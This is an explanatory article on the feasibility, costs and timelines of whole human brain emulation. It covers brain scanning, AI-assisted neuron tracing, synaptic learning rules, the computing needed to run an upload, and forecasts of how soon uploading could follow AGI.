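The memo puts the cost of the one-year scan at about $4 billion in total, or $1 billion to $2 billion for microscope parts. The $4 billion would buy 16,000 finished microscopes at $250,000 each, close to what similar machines cost now. The lower figure covers components at $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, if someone manufactures them in bulk with 500 to 2,000 assembly workers. Neither figure includes the chemicals, for which the memo gives no price, or the 1,000 to 2,000 people (or equivalent robots) who would process the tissue, so the $4 billion covers only the microscopes. Both figures also assume one round of staining. With four rounds, everything would have to be imaged four times, which would take 64,000 microscopes to finish within the year.

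Some of the memo's supporting figures are wrong. In one appendix, a one-millimetre block swells 16-fold to 16 centimetres across and 4 litres in volume. The correct figures are 1.6 centimetres and 4 millilitres, so the gel in process at any moment would total under 30 litres, not the 25 to 30 cubic metres the appendix allows for. Another entry gives 6.5 hours to image a block, but that is the published time for a thousandth of a block. Even with the faster optics, a block would occupy a microscope for nearly five days. Neither error affects the count of 16,000, which comes from a separate calculation, but the figures for space and scheduling deserve little weight.

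Manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of these kinds a year, so making 16,000 would take decades at the present rate. The instruments are simple by industrial standards, and the memo's writer expects the supply of components to limit production more than assembly does. AI could design the factory quickly, but the factory would still have to be built.

Storing the images is less of a problem. Collins and colleagues calculated that a human brain would produce about 206 exabytes (206 billion gigabytes) of raw data, which would fill about $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without much harm to the tracing. If it worked as well on these images, the disks would cost less than $20 million. Aligning the images is harder to judge, because no good public estimate exists of what it would take. If technicians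 cut the brain into millimetre blocks, software would have to rejoin 1.2 million of them after each had swollen slightly differently, and an axon 10 centimetres long would cross about 100 cuts.

### What AI has done for tracing

AI has already made the most difference to tracing, where people used to do nearly all the work and still do a good deal. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent three years correcting an automatic tracing of the male fly's neurons, about 44 person-years of work. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex whose tracing had received 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024, when some cells were still traced far more completely than others.

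Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated in its 2023 *Scaling up connectomics* that proofreading a map of a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons, in an essay for Asimov Press, reports costs of $200 million to $300 million for the imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The whole project might have taken 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. On these figures, proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total cost.

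Much of the software written since then works on that share. In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues trained a model on proofreaders' corrections to earlier tracings and tried it on the male fly. They estimate that it would deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% less cost. It also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which saved about four person-years of work but added only 1.3 percentage points to the share of connections captured. The tracer in *Probe-EM* (2026) cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%. These savings are useful, but a mouse brain would require a reduction closer to a hundredfold.

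Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, comes nearer. It cuts the image into neuron fragments, lists the ways they might fit together, and scores each candidate by whether the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. On axons from mouse cortex, its developers report about ten times fewer errors than the previous best system, and up to 84 times faster proofreading than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. The full 84-fold gain would cut Wellcome's 100,000 person-years to about 1,200. Schons gives a speed of 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 working years. At the pay implied by Wellcome's figures, proofreading would cost between $80 million and $800 million, which is roughly as much as the imaging rather than far more.

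E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, instead changes the tissue so that neurons are easier to tell apart. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, injected viruses carrying genes for 18 small protein tags into the hippocampus of a living mouse. Each neuron took up a random subset of the genes, giving 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. After expanding the tissue and staining for each tag, the team could tell where one neuron ended and its neighbour began. They could follow a labelled neuron about eight times further before making an error than with a single label, and could rejoin branches across gaps of hundreds of microns. That would make it much easier to trace neurons across lost sections and the cuts between blocks.

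These tests covered about 10 million cubic microns, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. The gain applies only to neurons that took up the tags. The tags also leave fewer staining channels for detecting molecules. The team used 18 of its 23 channels to identify cells and only five for synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists the approach as unproven at scale. To upload a person, doctors would have to infect neurons throughout the brain while the person was alive, because living cells have to make the tags. The method would not work on a brain already preserved after death.

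Schons estimates that combining PATHFINDER, the barcodes and better expansion microscopy could produce a mouse connectome in five years for about $100 million. Payne, who leads E11 Bio, had already predicted a hundredfold cut in cost and a mouse connectome within five years of December 2024, assuming his group could image about ten times more tissue each year. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, gives a lower figure of about $30 million. Schons relies on the barcodes, so his estimate isn't an independent check on Payne's. Both estimates depend on steep improvements continuing for several years, and neither describes an existing system. But the older estimates of billions of dollars are also out of date, because PATHFINDER improves the most expensive step.

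Even these gains would not make it practical to proofread a whole human brain. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. At the speeds estimated for PATHFINDER, they would still take between three and nine million person-years. A human scan will be practical only if tracing needs almost no human help. AGI would very likely make that possible, because tracing is a matter of recognising patterns in images and people have already made millions of corrections it could learn from. Nearly all the remaining time would then be spent on microscopy and chemistry.

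Lisa Thiergart raised a more radical shortcut in the discussion with Dalrymple. An AI might study complete samples of tissue, then fill in the gaps in a sparser scan, so nobody has to image every cubic micron. This could work for features that most brains share. But an individual's memories presumably cannot be predicted from other people's brains, so an AI that filled them in would be inventing part of the person.

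### Could a superintelligence scan a living brain?

All of these methods kill the patient or begin with a dead brain. Many people hope that superintelligence would find a gentler one. The memo's writer thinks this is unlikely because the signals that leave a living brain are weak and a scan would have to extract so much information.

Weak signals are a strong argument against any scanner that stays outside the head. Tissue scatters light, which confines imaging of single cells to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. MRI reaches the whole brain, but its signal comes from the atoms in each small cube of tissue, so smaller cubes give weaker signals. The memo takes about 100 microns as the resolution of brain-activity MRI, and a cube 15 nanometres across has about 300 billion times less volume. Averaging repeated measurements can recover a weak signal, but the time required grows with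 the square of the shortfall. With the same scanner, a measurement that now takes one second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Better magnets and detectors would help, but they would need to improve enormously. X-rays penetrate well, but participants in the Dalrymple discussion worried about the damage they do even to dead, fixed tissue.

The memo's objection about data applies to methods that send images out of a living brain, but not to devices that work out the wiring inside the brain and send only the result. The memo estimates that the wiring would come to a few petabytes once software has extracted it from the images, and questions whether any channel could carry that much out without harm. But three petabytes spread over a year is about 95 megabytes a second, roughly what a fast home internet connection carries. The raw images would be hundreds of thousands of times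 larger.

The remaining option, and the usual reply, is nanotechnology. The devices would have to get within nanometres of 170 trillion synapses. If there were a billion of them, each would have to examine a synapse every three minutes for a year, without overheating the tissue, blocking blood vessels or disturbing the connections it was measuring. No one has shown that physics forbids this, and the memo's writer admits to not having tried very hard to rule it out, but nobody has a design. Existing proposals fall short of a non-destructive scan. "Neural dust", tiny implants that communicate by ultrasound, would record neurons firing, not their wiring, and the survey of the field calls even that use speculative. Sandberg's dream instrument, a "disassembly chip" covered in sensors, would be a far better scanner than any microscope, but it would take the brain apart as it identified every protein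 on each tissue surface. He thinks engineers could design parts of it now, long before anyone could build them.

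## Turning a scan into a working brain

A finished scan would be a static record of a brain. It would show which neurons connect, how large each synapse is and, with enough staining, some of the proteins. Functionalisation has to turn this record into a working model that learns as well as signals. Engineers usually train an artificial neural network first and then run it with its connections fixed, but in a living brain the signals that carry a thought also alter the synapses they pass through.

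Some of these changes take milliseconds and others take weeks, and neuroscientists know less about the slower ones.

| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron adds up its inputs and fires | Well-tested equations, some of them decades old |
| Up to a few seconds | Recent use briefly weakens or strengthens a synapse | Simple models fit recordings well |
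| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength lastingly | Rules that fit particular laboratory protocols |
| Days to weeks | Synapses appear and disappear | Partial observations, no general rules |

### From milliseconds to weeks

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which Shiu's team used for the fly, has one equation for its voltage *V* between spikes:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *R* × *I*

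Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance, *V*₀ is the resting voltage, and *τ* sets how fast charge leaks away. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, simulating such a neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 tracks the sodium and potassium channels that produce the spike and can take more than a thousand. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments, so that distant branches do some of their own computing. Two to five compartments may often be enough, but nobody has settled how many a faithful emulation needs.

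Each detail added to a brain model also needs accurate parameter values. Different mixtures of ion channels can make a neuron fire in almost the same way, so a record of its spikes doesn't reveal which mixture it has, according to *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025). Two mixtures that produce matching spikes in one recording could still behave differently when the temperature or the inputs change.

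The next timescale is already modeled well. In a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, each synapse has a store of resources *x*, and a spike uses up a fraction *u* of what is left. The response is proportional to *u* × *x*, and the store then refills. If *u* is 0.5 and the spikes come too quickly for the store to refill, the second gets half the response of the first and the third gets a quarter. If *u* instead rises with each spike, the model reproduces synapses that briefly strengthen.

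Lasting changes in synapses are harder to model. The best-known rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when they fire in the opposite order. In this simple form, it cannot predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts. Later rules base the change on the calcium that enters the synapse. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* built one of these into a detailed model of a piece of cortex and tracked millions of synapses. Relatively few changed, and which ones did depended on the groups of neurons that fired together and on how synapses clustered along a branch. A rule based only on the timing of two neurons would therefore miss much of what determines which synapses change. The result depends on the chosen rule, though, and real cortex may behave differently.

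Biologists also keep finding more things for a plasticity rule to track. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* reports that when hippocampal synapses strengthen, the dendritic branch around them becomes more excitable, and that such changes can involve local protein production, ion channels and calcium stores. The same kind of synaptic change can also have different functions within the hippocampus. It appears to support memory for events at one set of synapses and may support learning from rewards at another, according to *Long-term potentiation*, a review of fifty years of research.

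For the slowest changes, researchers mostly have observations. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* tracked synapses in the hippocampus of mice over two weeks. After the mice learned to fear a signal, synapses on the dendrites reorganised, while those at the start of the axon became more stable. The sceptical 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is therefore too strong in claiming that nobody can follow particular synapses in an intact brain over hours or days, a claim on which part of its pessimism rests. But the mouse study recorded only the size and turnover of a sample of synapses, and a modeller would need far more data to write down a rule for these changes.

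### How far the wiring diagram goes

Davy Deng's view that a wiring diagram is not enough rests mainly on good evidence from the worm *C. elegans*. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used mutant worms to confirm that chemicals acting outside synapses help carry signals between neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since provided a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, which combines anatomy, gene activity and tests of which molecules bind to which receptors. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that few people had studied. So the information missing from a wiring diagram can be measured, at least in a worm. Deng would add to the diagram the chemical signature of every connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

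The best evidence that a wiring diagram can predict neural activity comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring diagram and adjusted only a few free parameters. It predicted how neurons respond across dozens of experimental conditions. Ila Fiete considers such results promising but points out in the McGovern Institute article that they rely on knowing roughly what the circuit does. We don't know this for most of the human brain.

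According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a fixed wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can determine which one is right. Such recordings help with a fly, but a person uploaded after death can't supply new ones, so the missing information would have to come from the scan. Some of it probably could, because Holler and colleagues combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy in mouse cortex and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

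A brain model can reproduce a behaviour even if most of its neurons are wrong, so matching the behaviour is weak evidence that the rest of the model is right. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports that removing neurons one after another from connectome-based models reveals compact circuits that still produce a particular behaviour.

### When the learning rules are missing or wrong

Most brain models leave out lasting synaptic change, including both of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs. A human emulation built this way might seem fine at first. Its wiring would hold a lifetime of memories and habits, and ongoing activity and short-term synaptic change could hold the last few sentences of a conversation. But it would forget anything new once those short-term traces faded, because its synapses could not store lasting memories of it.

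The memo's writer expects an emulation with frozen synapses to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Nobody has run such an emulation, so this is a guess, and it may be too pessimistic. People with severe amnesia can hold sensible conversations for years after they stop forming new memories of events. However, they can still learn some skills, and the rest of their synapses keep adjusting, unlike those of a frozen emulation.

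Slightly wrong update rules could do damage that is harder to notice. The emulation would still learn, but the way a different person might, like someone on a long course of a drug. Besides antidepressants and lost sleep, the memo's writer points to benzodiazepines, which impair memory formation, and to a single amino acid change in the enzyme COMT, which measurably affects how people think. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which the writer takes as a sign that fast signalling tolerates errors better than learning does.

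The comparison between drugs and surgery has limits. Benzodiazepines act on receptors that carry fast inhibition, so their effect on memory isn't evidence about update rules alone. Surgery removes tissue from one place, whereas a wrong equation would put the same error into every neuron of the type it describes. Still, small chemical changes clearly can alter mood and memory. Many of them work through gene activity and protein production, and current plasticity rules have no inputs for either. An emulation using these rules would probably drift from its original over days or months, perhaps into states no living brain can enter.

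### Finding the update rules

To find the rules, researchers need a large set of examples. Each would record a neuron's type, its state, the inputs it received, and how its state had changed some time later. The memo discusses three sources for these examples.

Coarse recordings of living human brains, such as functional MRI, are the easiest to get and the least useful. Each measurement averages over thousands to millions of neurons, and many different synaptic rules would produce the same average. After the makers of the Fudan simulation tuned it to MRI data, its signals correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input, although its synapses did not closely match any real person's. Models of this kind reproduce brain signals, but most cannot perform any cognitive task, according to *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026).

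The second source is neurons in a dish. Technicians would turn stem cells into neurons, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment, and read out their molecular state under a microscope. Fixing kills the cell, so each neuron gives one example. One of the memo's mostly AI-written appendices estimates the cost at $30 to $100 per neuron.

| Examples needed | Cultured neurons | Molecular simulation, today's algorithms |
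|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion |
| 1 million | about $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion | $2 trillion to $200 trillion (extrapolated) |

Nobody knows which row applies. Researchers worked out the timing rule for one type of synapse from hundreds of recordings, and have fitted models of single signalling pathways to between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements. No one has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron, so a million measurements would allow 1,000 to 10,000 for each, about as many as researchers have used to model a single pathway. The $100 million figure therefore looks optimistic.

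Conditions in a dish also differ from those in a brain. The cortical modelling team notes that the low calcium level around neurons in a living brain reduces plasticity, so neurons in a solution with more calcium may change too readily. Plasticity rules that depend on large groups of neurons firing together may not show up in a dish at all.

The third source is a computer simulation of the molecules inside a synapse. It would show every molecule at every moment, so the memo's writer thinks it might need 10 to 100 times fewer runs than experiments would. But the writer estimates that each run would cost $20,000 to $2 million, extrapolating from a smaller simulation by Bartol and colleagues. They simulated one signalling pathway, with about 1,000 molecules, in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which a synapse sits. Ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 processor-core hours.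 Simulating lasting change would mean covering minutes to hours and many more pathways.

AI could speed up simulations more than laboratory work. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but neurons would take just as long to mature and each measurement would cost about the same. With simulations, it could reduce both the number of runs and the computation each run takes, for instance by finding which molecules it can safely treat as averages. How much less computation each run would need is unknown. The simulation also requires data on how strongly each pair of molecules binds and how fast they react. Simulations of individual atoms could supply some of these numbers, but they cover at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. The rest would come from experiments, and someone would still have to check the finished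 rules against living neurons.

AI can already do part of the modelling. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a language model to guide a search through candidate models of activity in a simulated zebrafish, and found some that predicted the activity better than models people had designed. This was an easy setting, because the fish's true circuit was available and could be used to generate data.

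Most of this expense would probably come only once. People differ more in their wiring than in their update rules, so the rules from one project should largely work for the next person, though the COMT example shows they wouldn't fit perfectly. To adjust them, engineers who used molecular simulation could rerun it with the proteins that person's genes specify. If they relied on experiments instead, they might have to grow neurons from people with many different genes.

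### Letting a neural network fill the gaps

Another option is to skip the rules and train a neural network on brain data until it behaves like a brain. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a speculative essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes how this might work. One network would learn each brain region from whatever scans and recordings exist, and would also learn to make the regions together produce the right whole-brain signals. After training on many people and animals, it would need only a limited scan of a particular person, concentrated on the regions where people differ most. Engineers could replace its modules with biological models as these became available.

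The essay acknowledges that the single-neuron recordings come from one mouse, the electrical recordings of the whole brain from another and the wiring from a third, and that some regions have almost no data of any kind. It also leaves open how to train the network on whole-brain signals.

This approach does not capture the causes of a person's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A network trained on brain data would have far more information, but it would fill gaps in the same way, and its guesses would be too fluent for anyone to notice. It would be safer to use networks for parts of the brain that vary little between people, such as the early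 stages of vision, and to keep biological models for the regions that hold someone's memories.

### What it costs to run a person

Nobody can say how much computing an upload needs until somebody finds out how much detail it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates in 2008 ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The more detailed of the two reference models in the 2025 report gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and each synapse the Tsodyks–Markram rule. It updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second:

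- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million = 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The arithmetic alone would occupy about 209,000 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors. Moving the data around would take several times more.

Most of this computation is unnecessary because cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates process no spike. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives would run 10 to 50 times faster overall, according to the memo, and less precise arithmetic would roughly double the speed again. Simulating lasting synaptic change would offset some of this gain because it about doubles the memory and arithmetic needed. Memory then becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so simulating one person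 would need about 40,000 processors.

The memo's central estimate is 20,000, and its most optimistic is 10,000. Both depend on the assumption that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a model this detailed. Some of the deleted synapses might hold information the scan was meant to capture.

At $2 per processor-hour, 20,000 processors cost $40,000 an hour. Running one person for a year would cost

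$40,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $350 million,

or $175 million to $700 million across the memo's range. The memo's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026 would be enough for about 2,000 people, if the processors did nothing else.

Speed has a limit too. The simulation moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the processors must finish a step before any can begin the next. To run at *N* times real time, they must finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds. With 20,000 processors, each handles about 4.3 million neurons, which takes 11 microseconds per step. At five times real time, they have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to exchange spikes, but at ten times they have only 10, less than the neurons alone require. An upload that ran at five times real time would get five years of experience for its $350 million, or $70 million per year of experience.

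Even real-time simulation is far beyond what anyone has done. The Fudan simulation used much simpler neurons, and even its fastest run was 65 times slower than a brain. No one has published a test of sending spikes among tens of thousands of processors, so the estimate of five times real time could easily be too high for present hardware. The reference model also leaves out glia and hormones, and an upload would need at least a virtual body to provide its senses and carry out its movements.

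For a year of running an upload to cost $35,000, a modest income in a rich country, the price would have to fall about 10,000-fold, or about 13 halvings. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a 2004 supercomputer with 10 terabytes of memory to a 2024 one with 5.4 petabytes, which means memory doubled about every 2.2 years. If the cost of running an upload halved at that pace, 13 halvings would take almost thirty years. AI might shorten this considerably by designing chips specifically for running uploads. Intel's Hala Point, a machine that computes only when spikes arrive, already holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, but a human brain has about 1,300 times as many synapses.

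Better software may help more than better chips. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, hundreds of times fewer than even the memo's least demanding version of the detailed model requires. One way to approach that figure is to train a smaller network to imitate a finished emulation. According to the memo, this could work for the next few seconds of somebody's behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how their beliefs and memories develop over years. To produce the training data for that, engineers might first have to run the full emulation through those years, with all the computation it requires and with the person living through them.

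## How long after AGI uploading might arrive

How soon uploading follows AGI depends mostly on how much of the work is waiting for physical steps that AI cannot speed up, such as gels setting and neurons maturing.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that advanced AI would more likely than not produce within ten years all the technology people would develop over the next hundred if they kept up the pace of the last hundred. The ten years start when AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, on the same scale as the world's human researchers.

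MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On their 2025 figures, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the hardware for running models expanded about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold. They then allow for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and for people who work in parallel duplicating each other's efforts. With both included, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped getting bigger, it grows ten million-fold.

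That calculation counts only the thinking involved in research. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, still far below ten million. They also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment, since it could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on deciding which ones to run. But the allowance is a guess, and extra thinking can't speed up a step that simply takes time. Their better answer is that the century of progress is an average over all fields. Medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and simulation made up the difference. They expect slow experiments to hold back drug development, and much of the work on uploading is closer to drug development than to mathematics.

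In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience. He starts counting from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to direct laboratory work. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

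Amodei thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He counts expansion microscopy among the recent ones. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of bacterial immune systems since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He infers that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries, and that enough talent would make them at least ten times more frequent. He is very sceptical that biology could make a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments and new instruments need several rounds, each with its own delay.

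Amodei runs a company that sells AI and calls his predictions guesses, but he has kept to them. According to the forum post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, he wrote in August 2026 that curing most disease would be possible in about five to ten years.

### How slow steps cap the speed-up

Let *s* be the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and suppose AI does everything else *k* times faster. If the slow and fast parts can't overlap, the project takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time, so the whole thing speeds up by a factor of

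1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel. Suppose physical work takes a tenth of the time and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Making the AI another thousand times faster would only raise this to about 10, while halving the physical share to 5% would nearly double it, to 19.6. AI would therefore help more by finding ways to avoid slow experiments than by thinking faster between them.

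Amodei's tenfold compression corresponds to a physical share of about 10%. A hundred years of progress in one year would need a share of 1% or less. Amodei does not use the formula, and it describes a single project better than a whole field, where many teams can wait for their experiments at the same time. Uploading is much more like a single project, because most of its steps need the results of earlier ones.

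Opinions differ on how fixed the physical share is. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks can't be worked around, when AI would put far more intellectual labour into them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to work around more of the limits over time, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what now takes experiments on live animals. For uploading, the equivalent would be replacing most of the neuron experiments with molecular simulations.

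By 2026 AI had made more progress on the reasoning involved in research than on shortening the wait for experiments. The post that quotes Amodei's August prediction credits language models with discovering new theorems, finding unknown security flaws and designing new viruses, although they remained hopeless at other tasks. A computer can quickly check a proof or test a security flaw, but a biologist has to build and grow a new virus to find out whether the design works. The best AI tools in brain mapping, which trace neurons and search for models of their activity, also work from images and recordings that researchers have already collected.

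Nobody has measured the physical share for uploading. If uploading would take people 20 years without AGI, a physical share of 5% would cut that to one year, 10% to two years, and 25% to five.

### Adding up the steps

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists three steps that even a superintelligence could not skip, which avoids having to estimate a share. The steps run largely one after another.

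| Step | Shortest | Longest | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the update rules | 3 months | 12 months | Each batch of neurons matures for 1 to 3 months |
| Scan, emulate and test mice | 2 months | 4 months | Each round of testing takes weeks to months |
| Scan the person | 2 months | 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months | |

The shortest estimate for finding the update rules assumes two batches of neurons, one to work out the rules and another to check them. If simulations turn out to be a poor substitute for experiments, the estimate rises to three or four batches. The time for the mouse trials allows for one or two attempts.

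The memo's very optimistic total is "roughly 6 months", slightly less than the sum of its shortest times, perhaps because some steps could overlap a little. This requires simulations to do most of the work, everything to succeed on the first try, and somebody to spend about $10 billion on equipment. The writer thinks it could easily take more than a year. However, the memo's summary puts uploading "several years after AGI", which is longer than the sum of even the slowest times in the table.

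Most of the $10 billion goes toward making the human scan faster. A scan that would take 16,000 microscopes a year needs at least 96,000 to finish in two months, and more because the chemistry takes up part of that time. This schedule assumes that factories would build the microscopes while the neuron experiments were still running, so the design would have to be settled before the mouse trials had shown whether the scan collects the right information. A more careful team would wait for the trials and have to add the manufacturing time to the total.

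Each time the mouse trials showed that the update rules were wrong, the team would need another three to five months to grow a new batch of neurons (one to three months) and repeat the trial cycle (about two months). The memo also raises the possibility that a cautious team would test the process on other species, such as monkeys, before trying it on a person.

None of these figures includes time to observe how the finished upload behaves over the long run. Testing whether its memory and character hold up for five years requires simulating five years of its experience. At five times real time, the likely maximum on present hardware, that would take a year and raise the totals to 19 and 32 months. Running more copies would not shorten the test, because a hundred uploads that each live through five months would not show what happens in the fifth year. Hardware that ran the upload at 100 times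 real time would cut the test to 18 days, but its processors would have only one microsecond for each step of the simulation, about as long as a message takes to make a round trip across the network.

A team could also settle for a shorter test. One month of the upload's experience takes six days. That might be enough for a scientist studying the brain, but it would give little evidence to a person who hoped to live for centuries.

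### What forecasters expect

The forecasts below measure different things, and none of them comes from a tested model.

| Forecast | What it gives | How its makers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 memo | Six months after AGI at best, more likely over a year | One writer, with help from an AI model, added up the steps |
| Amodei, 2024 | Probably more than 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | His own judgement |
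| Metaculus, November 2025 | 1% chance within five years of AGI | 76 forecasters on a public website |
| Schons, 2025 | Late 2040s, possibly decades later, without AGI | His own estimate, after a year of research |
| Survey of experts, early 2025 | 50% chance of a conscious computer of any kind by 2050 | Median answer of 67 people |

Schons's estimate comes from his essay for Asimov Press, which draws on 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and discussions with more than 50 researchers. In a passage the memo quotes, he guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Both dates also depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, which *State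 of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests could happen within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most.

Schons's estimates allow for substantial help from AI, but he doubts that speedups on some steps will compound across a process of dozens of interdependent steps. According to the memo, the late 2040s would bring only a generic human brain with frozen synapses, and a faithful upload of a particular person would come later. The point about frozen synapses is debatable, since Schons's requirements include rewiring, but he does not promise a copy of any particular person.

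Amodei considers uploading "almost certainly possible in principle". He thinks technological and societal obstacles will probably keep it outside his five to ten years, though he doesn't describe them. This is hard to reconcile with Schons's forecast, which puts human emulation in the late 2090s at the latest, some 73 years after he wrote. If AI fits a hundred years of neuroscience into five to ten, 73 years of work would take about four to seven, within Amodei's period. So Amodei must think either that people would need more than a century to develop uploading without AI, or that AI would speed up uploading much less than the rest of neuroscience. The second seems more likely, because many of the steps must be done in order and many people might object.

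Metaculus forecasters are the most doubtful. In November 2025, they gave a 1% probability on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (will_aldred, 2024). They gave 65% on a similar question about whether radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI, so they do expect AI to transform medicine quickly. The uploading question closes in January 2036, so it can resolve on schedule only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031.

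*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of one by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital mind to be an AI system built by machine learning. Since a conscious upload would be a digital mind, these figures are upper limits on the chance that respondents with consistent views would give to conscious uploading, and their estimates for it could be far lower.

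The survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. The seven professional forecasters gave a median probability of 15% for a digital mind by 2040, while the medians for AI researchers and for specialists in digital minds were both about 50%. Seven is a small group, but the difference is a good reason not to rely heavily on the overall median.

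### Why the forecasts differ

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters start counting at different points. Caviola and Saad define AGI as an AI system that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Amodei's "powerful AI" is well beyond that. The memo's writer counts from AGI, but the months in the table assume that superintelligent AI is already doing the work. If superintelligence arrives two years after AGI, the memo's six months become two and a half years from AGI. One of the survey's respondents pointed out that the world would also need time to build up enough energy supply for everything people wanted to do with AGI.

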